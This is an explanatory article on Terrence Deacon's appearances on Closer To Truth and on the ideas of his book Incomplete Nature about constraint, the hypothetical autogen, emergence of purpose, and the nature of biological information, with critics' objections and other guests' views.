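# Terrence Deacon's interviews on Closer To Truth about information, mind and emergence

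## Deacon, the programme and what he recorded for it

Terrence Deacon, an American anthropologist who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, works in neuroanthropology and studies the human brain as a product of evolution. Robert Lawrence Kuhn has interviewed him for the American public television series Closer To Truth on biological information, language, social behaviour, and artificial intelligence. The interviews are online as a handful of short videos and as parts of two broadcast programmes. They are hard to judge without the long and difficult book they draw on, *Incomplete Nature: How Mind Emerged from Matter* (2011), in which Deacon tries to explain how purpose and meaning could arise in a world made of physics and chemistry.

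Deacon's Harvard doctorate, finished in 1984, dealt with the neural connections in monkey brains that correspond to the language areas of the human brain, as he told Preosti, Russo and colleagues (2020) in *The Human Brain and the Evolution of Language*. He taught at Harvard for eight years, then moved to Boston University in 1992 and later to Berkeley. *Terrence Deacon*, a profile from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, also credits him with work on transplanting fetal neural tissue between species. His first book, *The Symbolic Species* (1997), argued that language and the brain shaped each other's evolution, and it won the Staley Prize in anthropology. Deacon had come to think that much of the mystery about the origin of language was confusion about what a sign is, so his second book goes further back, to the origin of life, and asks how anything could be a sign of something else.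 Some critics complained that the second book leaned on earlier work by Alicia Juarrero and Evan Thompson without citing them properly, but a Berkeley investigation cleared him.

Closer To Truth has been on the air since 2000. It describes itself as a weekly half-hour show on more than 200 public stations, which Kuhn created, writes and hosts, with the filmmaker Peter Getzels as co-creator and director. Kuhn's own foundation produces it, according to the programme's *Meet the Team*. Its interviews appear mainly as clips, which are short online videos of a single guest answering Kuhn's questions, and in broadcast episodes, which are closer to essays by Kuhn with guests in them.

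Closer To Truth's *What is Biological Information?*, an episode with a full transcript, shows how the essay works. Kuhn opens alone with something that puzzles him, visits five guests in turn, speaks a linking paragraph after each, and closes with a list of what he has learned. The linking paragraphs can be inaccurate. Alan Love, a philosopher of biology at the University of Minnesota, tells Kuhn that biologists sometimes talk of information where causal language "would actually do just fine and be more precise". Moments later, Kuhn says in the narration that Love advises caution because "simple causal or descriptive language is often imprecise", which is nearly the opposite. This is probably a slip in the script, but it is a good reason not to treat Kuhn's summary of any guest, including Deacon, as the guest's own view.

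### The appearances

Deacon appears in at least four clips and two broadcast episodes. The episodes are part of a project on the philosophy of biology, and Closer To Truth lists their season numbers and running times. The clips cover the same topics.

| Title or topic series | Form | Place | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of Biological Information | clip | series in two parts | about 8 to 9 minutes (series average) | unknown |
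| Philosophy of Communications & Language | clip | series of 6 clips | just under 8 minutes (series average) | unknown |
| Philosophy of Evolutionary Culture & Social Behavior (Part II) | clip | second part of its series | unknown | unknown |
| Philosophy of Transhumanism & Artificial Intelligence (AI) | clip | series of 5 clips | about 7 minutes (series average) | unknown |
| What is Evolutionary Developmental Biology? | broadcast episode, 4 guests | Season 23, Episode 3 | 26:46 | unknown |
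| What Does Transhumanism Foreshadow? | broadcast episode, 8 guests | Season 27, Episode 8 | 26:47 | podcast release 17 September 2025 |

Each average is the total length of a series divided by its number of clips. Closer To Truth lists six videos totalling 46:54 for the language series and five totalling 36:01 for transhumanism and AI. The averages are rough guides, because any one clip may be much longer or shorter. The blog Art & Theology reports segments of three to twelve minutes in the site's interviews on art and religion. The site's listings also differ, with one showing five videos in the second part of the information series and another showing four.

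Closer To Truth shows no running time, date or transcript with Deacon's clips on language and social behaviour. The other two clips have undated, reposted blurbs in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Terrence Deacon — Philosophy of Biological Information* and *Terrence Deacon — Philosophy of Transhumanism & Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The blurbs contain the programme's questions but none of Deacon's answers. In one, the programme asks whether computational biology is "transformational"; the other introduces AI and "interventions in the human body" in the same words used to introduce the whole five-guest series. Without a transcript of any of the four clips, attributing a particular argument to one of them would be guesswork. Deacon's arguments on those subjects have to come from his books, papers and interviews elsewhere, each cited by name.

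It is also unclear when Kuhn filmed Deacon, which matters most for the remarks on AI. The release of Closer To Truth's podcast *What Does Transhumanism Foreshadow?* (2025) gives only the latest possible date. The same biology project supplied episodes to Seasons 23 and 27, with Deacon in both. If Kuhn filmed him in one sitting and used the footage over several seasons, Deacon made the remarks on AI well before their release. He may therefore not have had the machines of September 2025 in mind when he discussed what machines cannot do.

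The other broadcast episode with Deacon is about evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo", the study of how changes in the way embryos grow affect the evolution of species. Closer To Truth lists him with Love and two other philosophers, Alex Rosenberg and Rachell Powell.

Deacon's *Incomplete Nature* is about emergence, the idea that organised wholes can have properties and powers that their parts lack. Surprisingly, he is not among the six guests in Closer To Truth's *How do Reductionism and Emergence Dance?* (2025), who include Richard Dawkins and Denis Noble. He is also missing from the broadcast episode on biological information, although he recorded a clip on that topic. No clip of his is known from the site's three-part series on reductionism and emergence, and none is known on consciousness.

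Closer To Truth's *Landscape of Consciousness*, an online catalogue of theories of consciousness based on a long article by Kuhn, has two entries on Deacon. The first, *Deacon's Self-Organized Constraint and Emergence of Self*, summarises the 2011 book and a short *New Scientist* article from the same year. The second, *Deacon's Symbolic Communication (Human Consciousness)*, draws on *The Symbolic Species* and a personal communication from Deacon in 2024. According to a footnote, the two theories might fit together, but for now they differ enough to be listed separately. Both entries are summaries with a few quoted phrases rather than interviews, but they show how the programme interprets Deacon's views.

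Closer To Truth's profile of Deacon, *Terrence Deacon*, also mentions a podcast episode called "The Deep Dive", about his work on the origin of molecular information. Deacon generated the episode with AI, and listeners could mistake the AI's wording for his own.

### The problem of what is missing

Physics describes what is present. A physicist could report every physical detail of a stopped heart, including its mass, its temperature and the chemistry of its muscle, and still leave out its function, the pumping that is supposed to be happening but isn't. Purposes and meanings also involve something absent. A woman runs for a train because she wants to be on it, though she isn't on it yet and may never be. The word "Atlantis" refers to a city that no one can visit. In each case something absent seems to make a difference to what is present, and physics has no obvious place for an absent cause.

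Deacon rejects two familiar ways out. One treats talk of purpose as shorthand for ordinary mechanical causes, so that strictly speaking nothing is ever for anything. The other adds something non-physical, such as a soul or a life force. The book aims instead to reconcile with science a kind of causation "depending specifically on absent features and unrealized potential", as quoted in the Brain Science Podcast's *Terrence Deacon (Podcast Interview)*. According to Doyle's (2012) *BioScience* review, *Incomplete Nature*, Deacon argues that purpose appears together with life itself and is not a product of natural selection.

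That last clause is bold because Deacon needs a rudimentary kind of purpose to exist before selection begins. A common view among philosophers of biology is that selection comes first and function follows, so that hearts are for pumping because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring.

He builds the argument from three terms, one ordinary and two he coined. The ordinary one is *constraint*, a restriction on what a system can do, so that fewer states occur than are physically possible. A loose cartwheel, for example, can move in six independent ways, by travelling in three directions and turning about three axes. When it is pinned onto a fixed axle, it loses five of these and can only spin, which is what makes it useful. That usefulness depends on the hole at its hub, where there is no wood.

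One might fairly object that the hole does nothing and that the wheel turns because of the wood around it. A wheelwright could specify the hub by saying where the wood goes, and never mention a hole. A reply on Deacon's behalf is that a wooden hub and a steel one have no material in common, yet both allow the wheel only to spin, so the restriction seems to explain the spinning. But a critic can accept all of that and still say that a restriction is just the arrangement of the material under another name. The hub shows that absence can be a helpful way to describe a mechanism, but Deacon needs more than the hub to show that absence is a further kind of cause.

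Deacon uses *absential* to describe a property that depends on something not present, such as a goal not yet reached or the thing a word refers to. For example, the word "milk" on a shopping list is a reminder to buy something because of its relation to milk that is still in the shop, and chemical analysis of the ink can't detect that relation.

*Ententional* is the wider term, for everything that is about, for or directed at something else. It covers function, meaning and purpose. A smoke alarm involves all three. Its function is to warn people, its noise means there is smoke, and the purpose of installing it was to guard against a fire that may never happen. Philosophers already use "intentional" for the way thoughts are about things, but Deacon wants a term that also covers cases with no thinker, such as the function of an enzyme.

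The theory depends on keeping these terms distinct, though they are easy to confuse. A stone with a hole in it, caught on a branch in a stream, is about as constrained as the cartwheel, but it has no purpose. Deacon therefore has to explain how constraints, which are everywhere, gave rise to the rarer phenomena of function and meaning. His answer moves up through three levels of dynamics, from heat spreading through a room, to self-organising patterns like whirlpools, to systems that preserve themselves. Near the end of the book he corrects his own subtitle, writing that "Mind didn't exactly emerge from matter, but from constraints of matter" (quoted in *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature*, 2012).

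### What fits into eight minutes

Publishers Weekly lists *Incomplete Nature* at 544 pages. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, an eight-minute clip holds about 1,200 words, including Kuhn's questions, or three to four printed pages. Guests have even less time in the broadcast episode on transhumanism, where eight of them share 26 minutes and 47 seconds. An equal split would give each three minutes and 21 seconds if Kuhn didn't speak, but he talks a good deal.

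A good deal of Deacon survives that kind of compression. He can state a thesis, contrast it with the view he rejects, and offer a picture like the wheel, which suits television. But the middle of the argument is lost. Plenty of people before Deacon have said that purpose emerges from matter. The book's contribution, if it has made one, is a worked account of how this could happen, in which each level depends on details of the one below. On the podcast Books and Ideas, in remarks that the Brain Science Podcast quotes on its website, Deacon said that the book grew out of dissatisfaction with systems theory, and that to account for ends and meanings "you need to figure out what's beyond self-organization". The argument depends mostly on that step, which is also the hardest to explain aloud. A writer at the Seattle paper The Stranger heard the podcaster Ginger Campbell interview Deacon about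 the book, and came away admiring but still confused. The writer concluded that understanding how Deacon gets from self-organisation to end-directedness "requires reading the book" (The Stranger's *Terrence Deacon and the Nature of Constraints* repeats the remark). This is only one listener, but if a whole podcast could not get the step across, a clip on another topic is unlikely to.

Longer conversations help to fill the gap. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 157*, for example, covers Deacon's account of how mind emerged, though the show warns that neither it nor Deacon has revised the text and asks people to check before quoting.

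The short format also makes Deacon's vocabulary easy to misunderstand. In the book, "information" and "self" have technical meanings that he takes chapters to set up. A clip hardly leaves time to define "ententional", let alone defend it, and viewers will naturally take the familiar words in their everyday senses. If Deacon says that a computer has no self, he means, in the book's terms, that the machine does not keep itself in existence by its own activity, which could be checked. Someone who has only seen the clip may hear a claim that machines have no soul.

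## How purpose and a self could emerge from physical processes

That technical sense of "self" is central to the first of the two Deacon entries in Closer To Truth's *Landscape of Consciousness*. Its main claim, as Kuhn summarises it, is that life and consciousness both depend on a self, meaning a process that generates and maintains its own constraints. A bacterium, unlike a rock, has a self under Deacon's definition, which Kuhn quotes: "an intrinsic tendency to maintain a distinctive integrity" despite outside disturbances and rising entropy (roughly, disorder).

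The summary is only three paragraphs long, and it states that constraints can become able to maintain themselves without explaining how. The entry's title is also a little unfortunate, because it attributes to Deacon a theory of "self-organized constraint" when his main complaint about earlier theories is that self-organisation is not enough. The missing steps are in his papers and in his long conversation with Jim Rutt on Rutt's podcast, The Jim Rutt Show.

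### What the mechanism leaves out

Old Faithful, a geyser in Yellowstone, erupts regularly because heat and pressure build up underground until the water bursts out, and then the cycle repeats. This keeps temperature and pressure within limits, much as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. In *The transition from constraint to regulation at the origin of life*, Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi point out that only the thermostat has a purpose, which comes from the people who designed it. As with the stopped heart, a full physical description of the thermostat could leave out that purpose.

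By keeping its temperature steady, a living body helps to preserve the system that does the regulating, which a thermostat and a geyser do not do. A warm room doesn't repair the thermostat, and a geyser's eruptions slowly wear away the channel that makes them regular.

Deacon thinks physics alone can produce this loop, and he wants to know which physical arrangement first did. Deacon and colleagues argue that appealing to natural selection "merely passes the buck", because selection works on things that already maintain and reproduce themselves.

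They have a similar complaint about autopoiesis, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory that a living thing is a system that produces its own components. If molecules make one another inside a membrane, the membrane must let in raw materials and let out waste at suitable rates, and it must grow in step with its contents. Something therefore has to regulate the exchange and the growth, but the theory was supposed to explain regulation.

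### Three levels of dynamics

Deacon suggested to Rutt that it might be better to think of emergence as something being taken away, rather than as the arrival of something new, which is how people usually see it. When sodium and chlorine combine to make table salt, for example, neither can behave as it did alone. In line with this idea, each of his three levels adds restrictions to the one below.

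The lowest level is *homeodynamics*, change towards equilibrium. For example, heat spreads through a room until the temperature is even. The air molecules keep moving after that, but the overall pattern stays the same. Deacon calls change in the direction a system takes by itself "orthograde" and change against that direction "contragrade". Contragrade change takes work. A refrigerator, for instance, can cool its contents only by heating the kitchen.

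The next level, *morphodynamics*, is self-organisation, in which a flow of energy produces regular form. Leijnen, Heskes and Deacon's *Exploring Constraint* gives the example of a liquid heated from below. Hot liquid rises while cool liquid sinks, and the two streams exchange heat sideways, which slows the heat's escape upwards. Under the right conditions the liquid settles into hexagonal cells that reduce this interference, and heat reaches the surface faster. The order comes entirely from downhill processes interfering with each other.

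Deacon told Rutt that a classic example is the whirlpool in a draining bath. The orderly motion, he said, stops the water from obstructing itself, so the bath empties sooner. The depth of the water drives the whirlpool, but the whirlpool makes that depth fall faster, and it disappears when the water is gone. It has a definite form, but nothing it does helps to keep it going, so it cannot fail at anything.

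The bath is a shaky example physically because a strong swirl over a drain can slow the outflow, so the heated liquid is a safer one. Researchers also disagree about whether systems in general tend to produce entropy as fast as they can, but Deacon and colleagues say that their argument doesn't depend on the answer. It needs only the weaker claim that a self-organised pattern does nothing to preserve the energy gradient it depends on, which is true of a whirlpool even if it drains the bath slowly.

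A snow crystal lasts longer, but only because it has frozen. Its shape records the air it fell through, and once it melts it can't rebuild itself. Deacon thinks the ability to rebuild requires a third level, *teleodynamics*, in which two or more self-organising processes preserve the conditions for one another.

### The autogen, step by step

Deacon's simplest case of teleodynamics is the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system that he called the "autocell" in earlier papers. He told Rutt that he wanted something concrete enough to stop him from smuggling purpose in unnoticed. In the version that Leijnen and colleagues describe, there are two reactions:

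A + B → C, with F as the catalyst

D + E → F + G, with C as the catalyst

A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being consumed by it. Here C catalyzes the production of F, and F catalyzes the production of C, so both multiply rapidly when there is enough raw material (A, B, D and E). Left to itself, the process soon stops because the raw material runs out and the catalysts drift too far apart to sustain each other's production.

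The by-product, G, has a shape that makes its molecules stick together in a sheet, which can fold into a closed shell like the protein coat of a virus. Shell-building is also self-limiting, because a growing shell uses up the G around it. But each process offsets the other's limitation. Catalysis replenishes the G, and since G is most plentiful where catalysis is fastest, shells tend to close around the catalysts. The shell then stops C and F from dispersing.

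Once the shell has closed, the chemistry inside stops. This avoids the trouble with membranes, since an inert autogen doesn't need to take in food or expel waste. Later, heat or a collision may break the shell open. If there is raw material nearby, the escaping catalysts become active again and produce more G, and a shell re-forms around some of them. If the contents spill widely enough, two or more shells may form, each with both catalysts inside, which is a crude form of reproduction. If there is no raw material, the catalysts drift away and the autogen doesn't re-form.

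Deacon and colleagues call this end-directed because a broken autogen tends towards a particular state, the closed shell, and reaching it restores the autogen's ability to repair itself again. Repair can fail, and the autogen continues only if it succeeds. When the shell breaks, the repaired shell doesn't yet exist, so it fits Deacon's idea of an absent goal. The self doesn't consist of particular molecules, since repairs could eventually replace every molecule while the relation between the two processes stayed the same.

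Self-repair alone doesn't show that something has goals. A chipped salt crystal will grow back its faces in sufficiently concentrated brine, and nobody thinks that salt has goals. But a crystal needs its building blocks ready-made, while the autogen makes its own shell molecules and keeps the means of making more. This seems enough for a thin notion of function. We can reasonably say that the shell is for keeping the catalysts together, because keeping them together is part of why the shell re-forms after a break. Deacon needed a function that doesn't depend on any history of natural selection, and this one doesn't. It is doubtful that the autogen has a goal in any richer sense. Deacon and colleagues themselves put "prefers" in quotation marks when they write that a self "prefers" survival to destruction.

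They also go further, describing the relation between the two processes as a constraint that is neither physical nor chemical. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 2012, dismissed this kind of argument. He wrote that an army can overrun a country though no single soldier can, but the army is just the soldiers "taken together". That phrase already covers how the parts are arranged, so Fodor's point would still hold if Deacon replied that the same molecules scattered across a pond would repair nothing. The autogen, like the cartwheel's hub, therefore gives no reason to believe in an extra cause.

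### Has anyone made one?

No one had built an autogen, as far as Deacon knew when he spoke to Rutt. Deacon and colleagues call it "only conceptual", but argue that someone could probably build it because chemists understand both of its component processes well. In *Origins of biological teleology*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) still describe it as "empirically realizable" and conclude that it provides a proof of principle for a simple form of teleological causality (causation directed towards an end). But a description of something that could be built is weaker proof than the thing itself. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) argue that each of the linked processes suppresses the other's tendency to undermine itself.

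The nearest thing to an experiment is the computer simulation by Leijnen and colleagues. They scattered 1,000 particles over a grid of 10 by 10 tiles and let them move, react and form crystals according to simple local rules. To measure order, they used the entropy of the particles' locations:

H = −(1/log₂ 100) Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of particles on tile i. H is 1 when the particles cover the grid evenly and 0 when they are all on one tile, so a low value means a strong constraint. In each time step, a crystal of n particles lost one with probability (1 + e^γ)^−n. After 1,000 steps, the researchers lowered γ, which made crystals more fragile, and ran the simulation for another 4,000. For comparison, they ran shell-building alone, adding G at the same rate but in random places, with no catalysts for the shells to contain.

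The coupling helped only in moderately bad conditions. When γ was lowered from 0 to −2, the coupled system kept its order while the uncoupled one mostly fell apart. For a crystal of ten particles, that change raises the chance of losing a particle at each step from about 0.1% to about 28%. At the harshest settings, the coupled crystals broke up too. When conditions stayed the same, shell-building alone produced more order than the coupled system. These results roughly fit Deacon's theory, since the coupling is meant to help the system survive disruption.

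The simulation is still far from real chemistry. Leijnen and colleagues wrote containment in as a rule, so that a growing crystal takes in catalysts from its tile, and the result can't show that real shells would close around real catalysts. For their comparison, they removed both the containment and the production of G near the catalysts, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The model also has no heat or kinetic energy, although the argument it illustrates is about energy gradients.

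In a further run, each new crystal had a random limit, from one to five, on how many catalysts it could hold. Some limits became much more common than others in the coupled system, which scored 0.649 on a scale where 1 means that all five are equally common. The score without the coupling was 0.995. Leijnen and colleagues call this selection, but new crystals inherited nothing, so it is selection only in the sense that some forms last better than others.

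### From a self to a conscious self

Deacon uses "sentience" very broadly. He asked Rutt to imagine an autogen whose shell weakens when raw-material molecules stick to it. It would tend to open where it could easily rebuild itself and stay shut elsewhere. Deacon counts this as the simplest form of sentience, though he doesn't suggest it involves awareness like ours. Plants have a more developed kind, which he calls vegetative. Subjective sentience comes with brains, which can represent things that aren't there.

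His explanation for brains begins with movement. A sea anemone fixed to a rock can manage with a diffuse network of nerves, but animals that travel have to anticipate what lies ahead, so they evolved sense organs and a brain at the front. In his account, the brain is a teleodynamic process inside a larger one, the body, and each helps to maintain the other.

Deacon then looks for the same three levels in the brain's activity. Background neural noise is the homeodynamic level. Regular patterns of activity are the morphodynamic level. He identifies mental representations with these patterns and compares them to melodies. The teleodynamic level arises when patterns that maintain the self must come into balance with patterns driven by the outside world. In the *Landscape* entry, Kuhn quotes Deacon as saying that this "reciprocal, self-organizing logic" must form the core of the conscious self.

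Deacon ties emotion to the work of disrupting what the brain was already doing. When a sudden noise interrupts a daydream, the brain has to spend energy to change course, and the resistance to that change is what the person feels. Kuhn's summary links emotion to metabolism's role in regulating the brain's dynamics and quotes Deacon's suggestion that conscious arousal "constantly shifts from region to region with changes in demand".

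This account has much weaker support than the autogen does. Busy parts of the brain do use more energy, but almost any theory of the brain would predict that. The analogy with the autogen is also loose. The autogen's shell keeps the catalysts together and the catalysts supply the shell, but Deacon didn't explain to Rutt how a pattern of activity caused by, for example, the sight of a chair helps to sustain the pattern that maintains the self. Without that explanation, his account describes patterns in balance but no clear equivalent of the autogen's mutual repair. A largely sympathetic review in Anthropoetics refers to "the great explanation of consciousness that never comes".

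The philosopher Colin McGinn was less sympathetic in *The New York Review of Books* in 2012. Deacon answered with a letter complaining that McGinn had ignored nearly 80 percent of the book and confused its theory with the mere self-organisation it rejects. McGinn replied that adding teleodynamics doesn't help, because liver cells and amoebas are also end-directed and would be conscious if end-directedness were enough to explain sentience.

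Deacon later told Rutt that a cell maintains itself but has no model of what might happen elsewhere, and that he reserves subjective sentience for systems that do. This explains why a liver cell might lack a mind, but not why a system with such a model should feel anything. The key points in the *Landscape* entry end with the question of whether constraint can explain experience or only self-regulating behaviour.

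In the letter, Deacon says only that his model provides "hints about mental experience", and McGinn objected that the book had claimed more. The passages in *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature* partly support McGinn. In one, Deacon writes that even "the locus of subjectivity" can be given "a concrete account". But in another, near the end of the book, he says he has done little more than offer a new way of framing the problem.

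McGinn had also named Juarrero and Thompson as predecessors. According to Higher Ed Dive, Berkeley's investigators cleared Deacon of plagiarism, acknowledging "considerable overlap in the issues discussed" but concluding that an email and internet campaign on behalf of his chief critic, Michael Lissack, had unfairly damaged Deacon's reputation.

Fodor admitted to skipping much of the book, but he found a serious problem in one of its sentences about emotion. Deacon writes that the work and tension involved in changing the brain's dynamics are "experienced as the intensity of emotion". But a theory of consciousness has to explain how anything can be experienced as anything. If Deacon dropped the phrase and said that the feeling simply is the work, he would need to explain why a refrigerator's work isn't felt. He could answer that a refrigerator has no self to maintain, but a liver cell does,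 so McGinn's objection would still apply.

Fodor also asked what consciousness is supposed to be the absence of. In the Rutt interview, Deacon answers that consciousness is always about something other than itself. That may be true, but it concerns what experiences are about, and Fodor was asking how they feel.

Deacon told Rutt that the "hard problem", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why brain activity comes with experience at all, resembles Zeno's paradox. Zeno's arrow must cover half the distance to its target, then half of what remains, and so on, so it seems never to arrive. Mathematicians dealt with the puzzle by learning to handle infinitely small quantities, and Deacon hopes to deal with the hard problem similarly by taking absence seriously. But his theory doesn't yet provide a way to work out which teleodynamic systems feel something, whereas calculus can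 be used to find when the arrow will land.

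## What biological information is, and why a signal is not yet a meaning

Biologists say that genes carry information and that cells send each other signals. Deacon thinks this way of talking conflates three things: *Shannon information*, the reduction of uncertainty when a signal arrives; *reference*, what the signal is about; and *significance*, the difference the signal makes to the ends of whatever interprets it. He makes this argument in his two-part essay *Shannon – Boltzmann – Darwin* (2007, 2008) and has kept to the distinction since. NYU Digital Humanities' *Recordings for N. Katherine Hayles and Terrence W. Deacon Event* (2023) includes the abstract of a talk in which he complains that people still reduce three meanings of "information" to properties of the signal.

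Deacon's best example is a true story he tells in the book chapter *Information or Noise?*. In 1960 Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T, built a 20-foot horn-shaped antenna in New Jersey to pick up faint signals bounced off a balloon satellite. Better satellites soon made the antenna unnecessary, and the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson took it over. They heard a faint hiss that was the same whether they pointed the antenna at the sky or at New York City, and it didn't vary with the seasons. They drove out the pigeons roosting in the horn and cleaned up the droppings, but the hiss remained.

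The physicist Robert Dicke, at nearby Princeton, had predicted that the Big Bang left a faint glow of heat, coming from every direction and stretched into microwaves by the expansion of the universe. The hiss matched his prediction, and Penzias and Wilson later won a Nobel Prize for finding it. Deacon asks when this radiation, which had been reaching the Earth since the Earth formed, became information.

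### Counting bits

Claude Shannon, who also worked at Bell Labs, found a way in the late 1940s to measure how much a communication channel can carry. The uncertainty before a signal arrives is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

This is the formula from the autogen simulation without its scaling factor. p is the probability of each possible signal, and Σ means summing over all of them. Suppose the antenna's meter has eight equally likely levels. Each has a probability of 1/8, and log₂(1/8) is −3, so each level contributes 3/8 and H is 3 bits. Reading the meter removes all uncertainty about the level, so it supplies 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick one level out of eight. If one level came up half the time and the other seven shared the rest equally, H would be only about 2.4 bits, because guessing the most common level would be right half the time.

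The calculation doesn't depend on the source of the hiss. A reading supplies 3 bits whether the hiss comes from pigeons, a faulty circuit or the Big Bang, and a chart of the readings would have held the same number of bits before and after the astronomers heard about Dicke's prediction.

Deacon criticizes people who forget that Shannon left meaning out, but he doesn't blame Shannon for doing so. Engineers needed a measure that would work for any message, and people can interpret the same sign in many ways. Dirt on a boot, for instance, might be evidence of where its owner has walked or of how rarely he cleans his boots. Deacon thinks Shannon's H measures only the capacity to carry information, and he regrets that "variety", the name the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby suggested, never caught on.

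Deacon also finds absence in the formula, since the 3 bits depend on seven readings that didn't occur. This is true, but the absence is modest, because the probabilities describe how the meter and its input behave, and an engineer could measure them without supposing that the missing readings cause anything.

### From a signal to its source

Deacon uses the second law of thermodynamics to get from capacity to reference. Under this law, a system left alone tends to drift towards its most likely state. Billiard balls can be scattered over a table in far more ways than they can form a neat triangle, so anyone who finds a triangle can infer that somebody arranged it. Similarly, if a medium is far from its most likely state, something outside has probably done work on it, and how it differs from that state is a clue to what did the work.

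The 2007 part of the essay also describes an antenna, which picks up a random hiss. Deacon expects this hiss from a receiver that nothing is influencing, and only a departure from it would be evidence of a star or perhaps a distant civilisation. The real antenna is a problem for this account, because the hiss that Penzias and Wilson heard was also random, yet it came from outside. It stood out because there was more of it than their equipment could account for, not because it had a pattern. Strictly speaking, nothing had done work on the antenna either, because the glow of the early universe is heat, and it made the receiver's output noisier rather than more orderly.

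In the second part of *Shannon – Boltzmann – Darwin*, Deacon (2008) loosens the rule for reference, requiring only that outside work could have changed the medium, whether or not it did. A burglar alarm that stays silent all night is evidence that nobody broke in, if a burglar would have set it off. This fits the Bell Labs case much better, because one of the most useful facts about the hiss was that it didn't change when the antenna turned. Radio noise from New York would have been stronger in one direction, so the unchanging hiss ruled out the city as the source.

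*Prolegomenon for a formal theory of referential information* (Deacon, 2014) bases reference on a possible "change" in the medium's entropy, which could be an increase. But the abstract of Deacon's *Information and reference* (2017) returns to a narrower version, in which outside influences drive the medium "to a less probable state". The looser 2014 version seems preferable, because the narrower one doesn't easily fit Deacon's best example.

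The essay is also ambiguous about what it means to reduce Shannon entropy (H). Reading a randomly moving meter removes 3 bits of uncertainty about the meter, even if the needle is responding only to the receiver's own circuits. If an outside transmitter holds the needle at one level, H drops to zero and further readings supply no bits, but the steady needle is good evidence of a transmitter. Deacon describes both the removal of uncertainty and the drop in H as reductions in entropy, but only the drop in H involves an outside source.

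Information theory has a separate quantity for the connection Deacon needs, called mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. He does guard against a different confusion in *Steps to a theory of reference & significance in information* (2015), where he insists that Shannon's entropy is "NOT equivalent" to the entropy of thermodynamics.

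Even a reliable physical connection doesn't settle what a signal is about. The radiation had crossed expanding space and the Earth's atmosphere before it entered the horn, and the amplifiers then added their own noise. A technician could have used the same output to look for a fault in the amplifiers. Deacon accepts that a signal's causal history limits what it can be about but doesn't narrow it to one thing. Every pebble on a beach also has a causal history, and he concedes that nothing in the account so far distinguishes information from any other physical event.

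### What makes a signal matter

Deacon thinks it is circular to explain a signal's meaning by saying that a mind interprets it. A wax seal stands for the owner of the ring that made it only when someone takes it that way. But then that person's thought must be about the owner, and a theory of information has to explain how a thought can be about anything.

He therefore looks for an interpreter without a mind, and finds it in self-maintaining systems, the simplest of which would be the autogen. If such a system's response to a signal affects its survival, the response can succeed or fail, and the signal matters to the system. Deacon later proposed measuring the significance of information by the work it saves a system in reaching its preferred condition.

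Deacon's example is a tree that sheds its leaves in autumn. As the days get shorter and cooler, the tree stops supplying its leaves, and they dry up and fall. Day length and temperature change together, but he points out that this alone doesn't make one information about the other. They are informative for the tree because winter threatens it. Trees that responded this way left more descendants than those that didn't, so the response could evolve without anything understanding the seasons.

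Deacon connects this to Darwin by comparing the variants in a population to the signals a source might send. If only one of eight equally common variants survives, variety falls by 3 bits, as it does when someone reads the meter, and the survivor's features reflect the environment that eliminated the other seven. Mutation is like noise on a telephone line, except that selection can make some of it useful.

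Deacon's account of error fits the Bell Labs story well. He writes that people can test an interpretation by acting as though it were correct and watching what happens. Penzias and Wilson did this when they cleaned the pigeon droppings out of the horn, which would have reduced the hiss if the droppings had caused it. The astronomers, unlike the hiss itself, could be correct or mistaken because they were trying to find something out.

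Significance depends on reference, and reference depends on Shannon information. Three changes to the antenna example illustrate this. If the needle sticks, only one reading is possible, so H is zero and no outside influence can show up. If the needle moves freely but the receiver is inside a sealed metal box, the readings carry bits, but they reflect only the receiver's own circuits. If the receiver is taken out of the box and abandoned, its readings vary with the sky, but nobody has any use for them.

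### What the programme's other guests say

Three philosophers of biology discuss the same problem in Closer To Truth's broadcast episode on biological information. Peter Godfrey-Smith calls his attitude to the fashion for information in biology "hold-your-horses". He accepts the genetic code as a real case of information, because genes have something like an alphabet and cells have a reliable process for reading it. The order of the units in DNA specifies the order of the amino acids in a protein. He doesn't think that what proteins then do in the body is also informational, or that evolution processes information.

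Deacon agrees that there must be a reader. Wonderfest's *Life's Information*, the announcement for one of his talks, states that without the cell's translation machinery the genetic code "isn't information about anything". The amount of information, as measured by Shannon's formula, also depends on the reader. Each of the code's 64 three-letter words can carry up to 6 bits, but the cell uses them to choose among only 20 amino acids, a choice that carries at most about 4.3 bits. Deacon notes that scientists can learn more about an organism's ancestry by sequencing its DNA than by studying its proteins.

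Deacon goes further than Godfrey-Smith in holding that genetic information is also about what a gene's products do in the organism, and about how they relate to the conditions that helped it survive in the past. An experiment from 1961 suggests that the code, at least, doesn't depend on either. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added artificial RNA to the contents of broken-up bacteria and got a chain made of a single amino acid, which gave them the first word of the genetic code. The machinery matched RNA to amino acid even though nothing in the test tube was keeping itself alive.

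Deacon could reply that living bacteria evolved the machinery and the scientists supplied the purpose, which explains where the code came from and why anyone cared about the result. But if he concluded that the reaction in the tube was only chemistry, he would be rejecting what Godfrey-Smith regards as the clearest case of information in biology.

Their views on evolution are closer than they sound. Deacon calls evolution a process that produces new information, but he adds that this information is available only to organisms, never to evolution itself.

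Paul Griffiths is suspicious of comparing organisms to computers. He tells Kuhn that people thought of organisms as clockwork in the 17th century and as steam engines in the 19th, so he isn't surprised that they thought of them as computers in the 20th. The genetic code can specify the order of amino acids, he says, but it can't contain instructions for growing a leg, for the same reason that he couldn't write a great novel in naval signal flags. Cells also cut up, rearrange and edit what they copy from genes, under the control of many molecules besides DNA. He concludes that DNA doesn't contain a program for building an organism.

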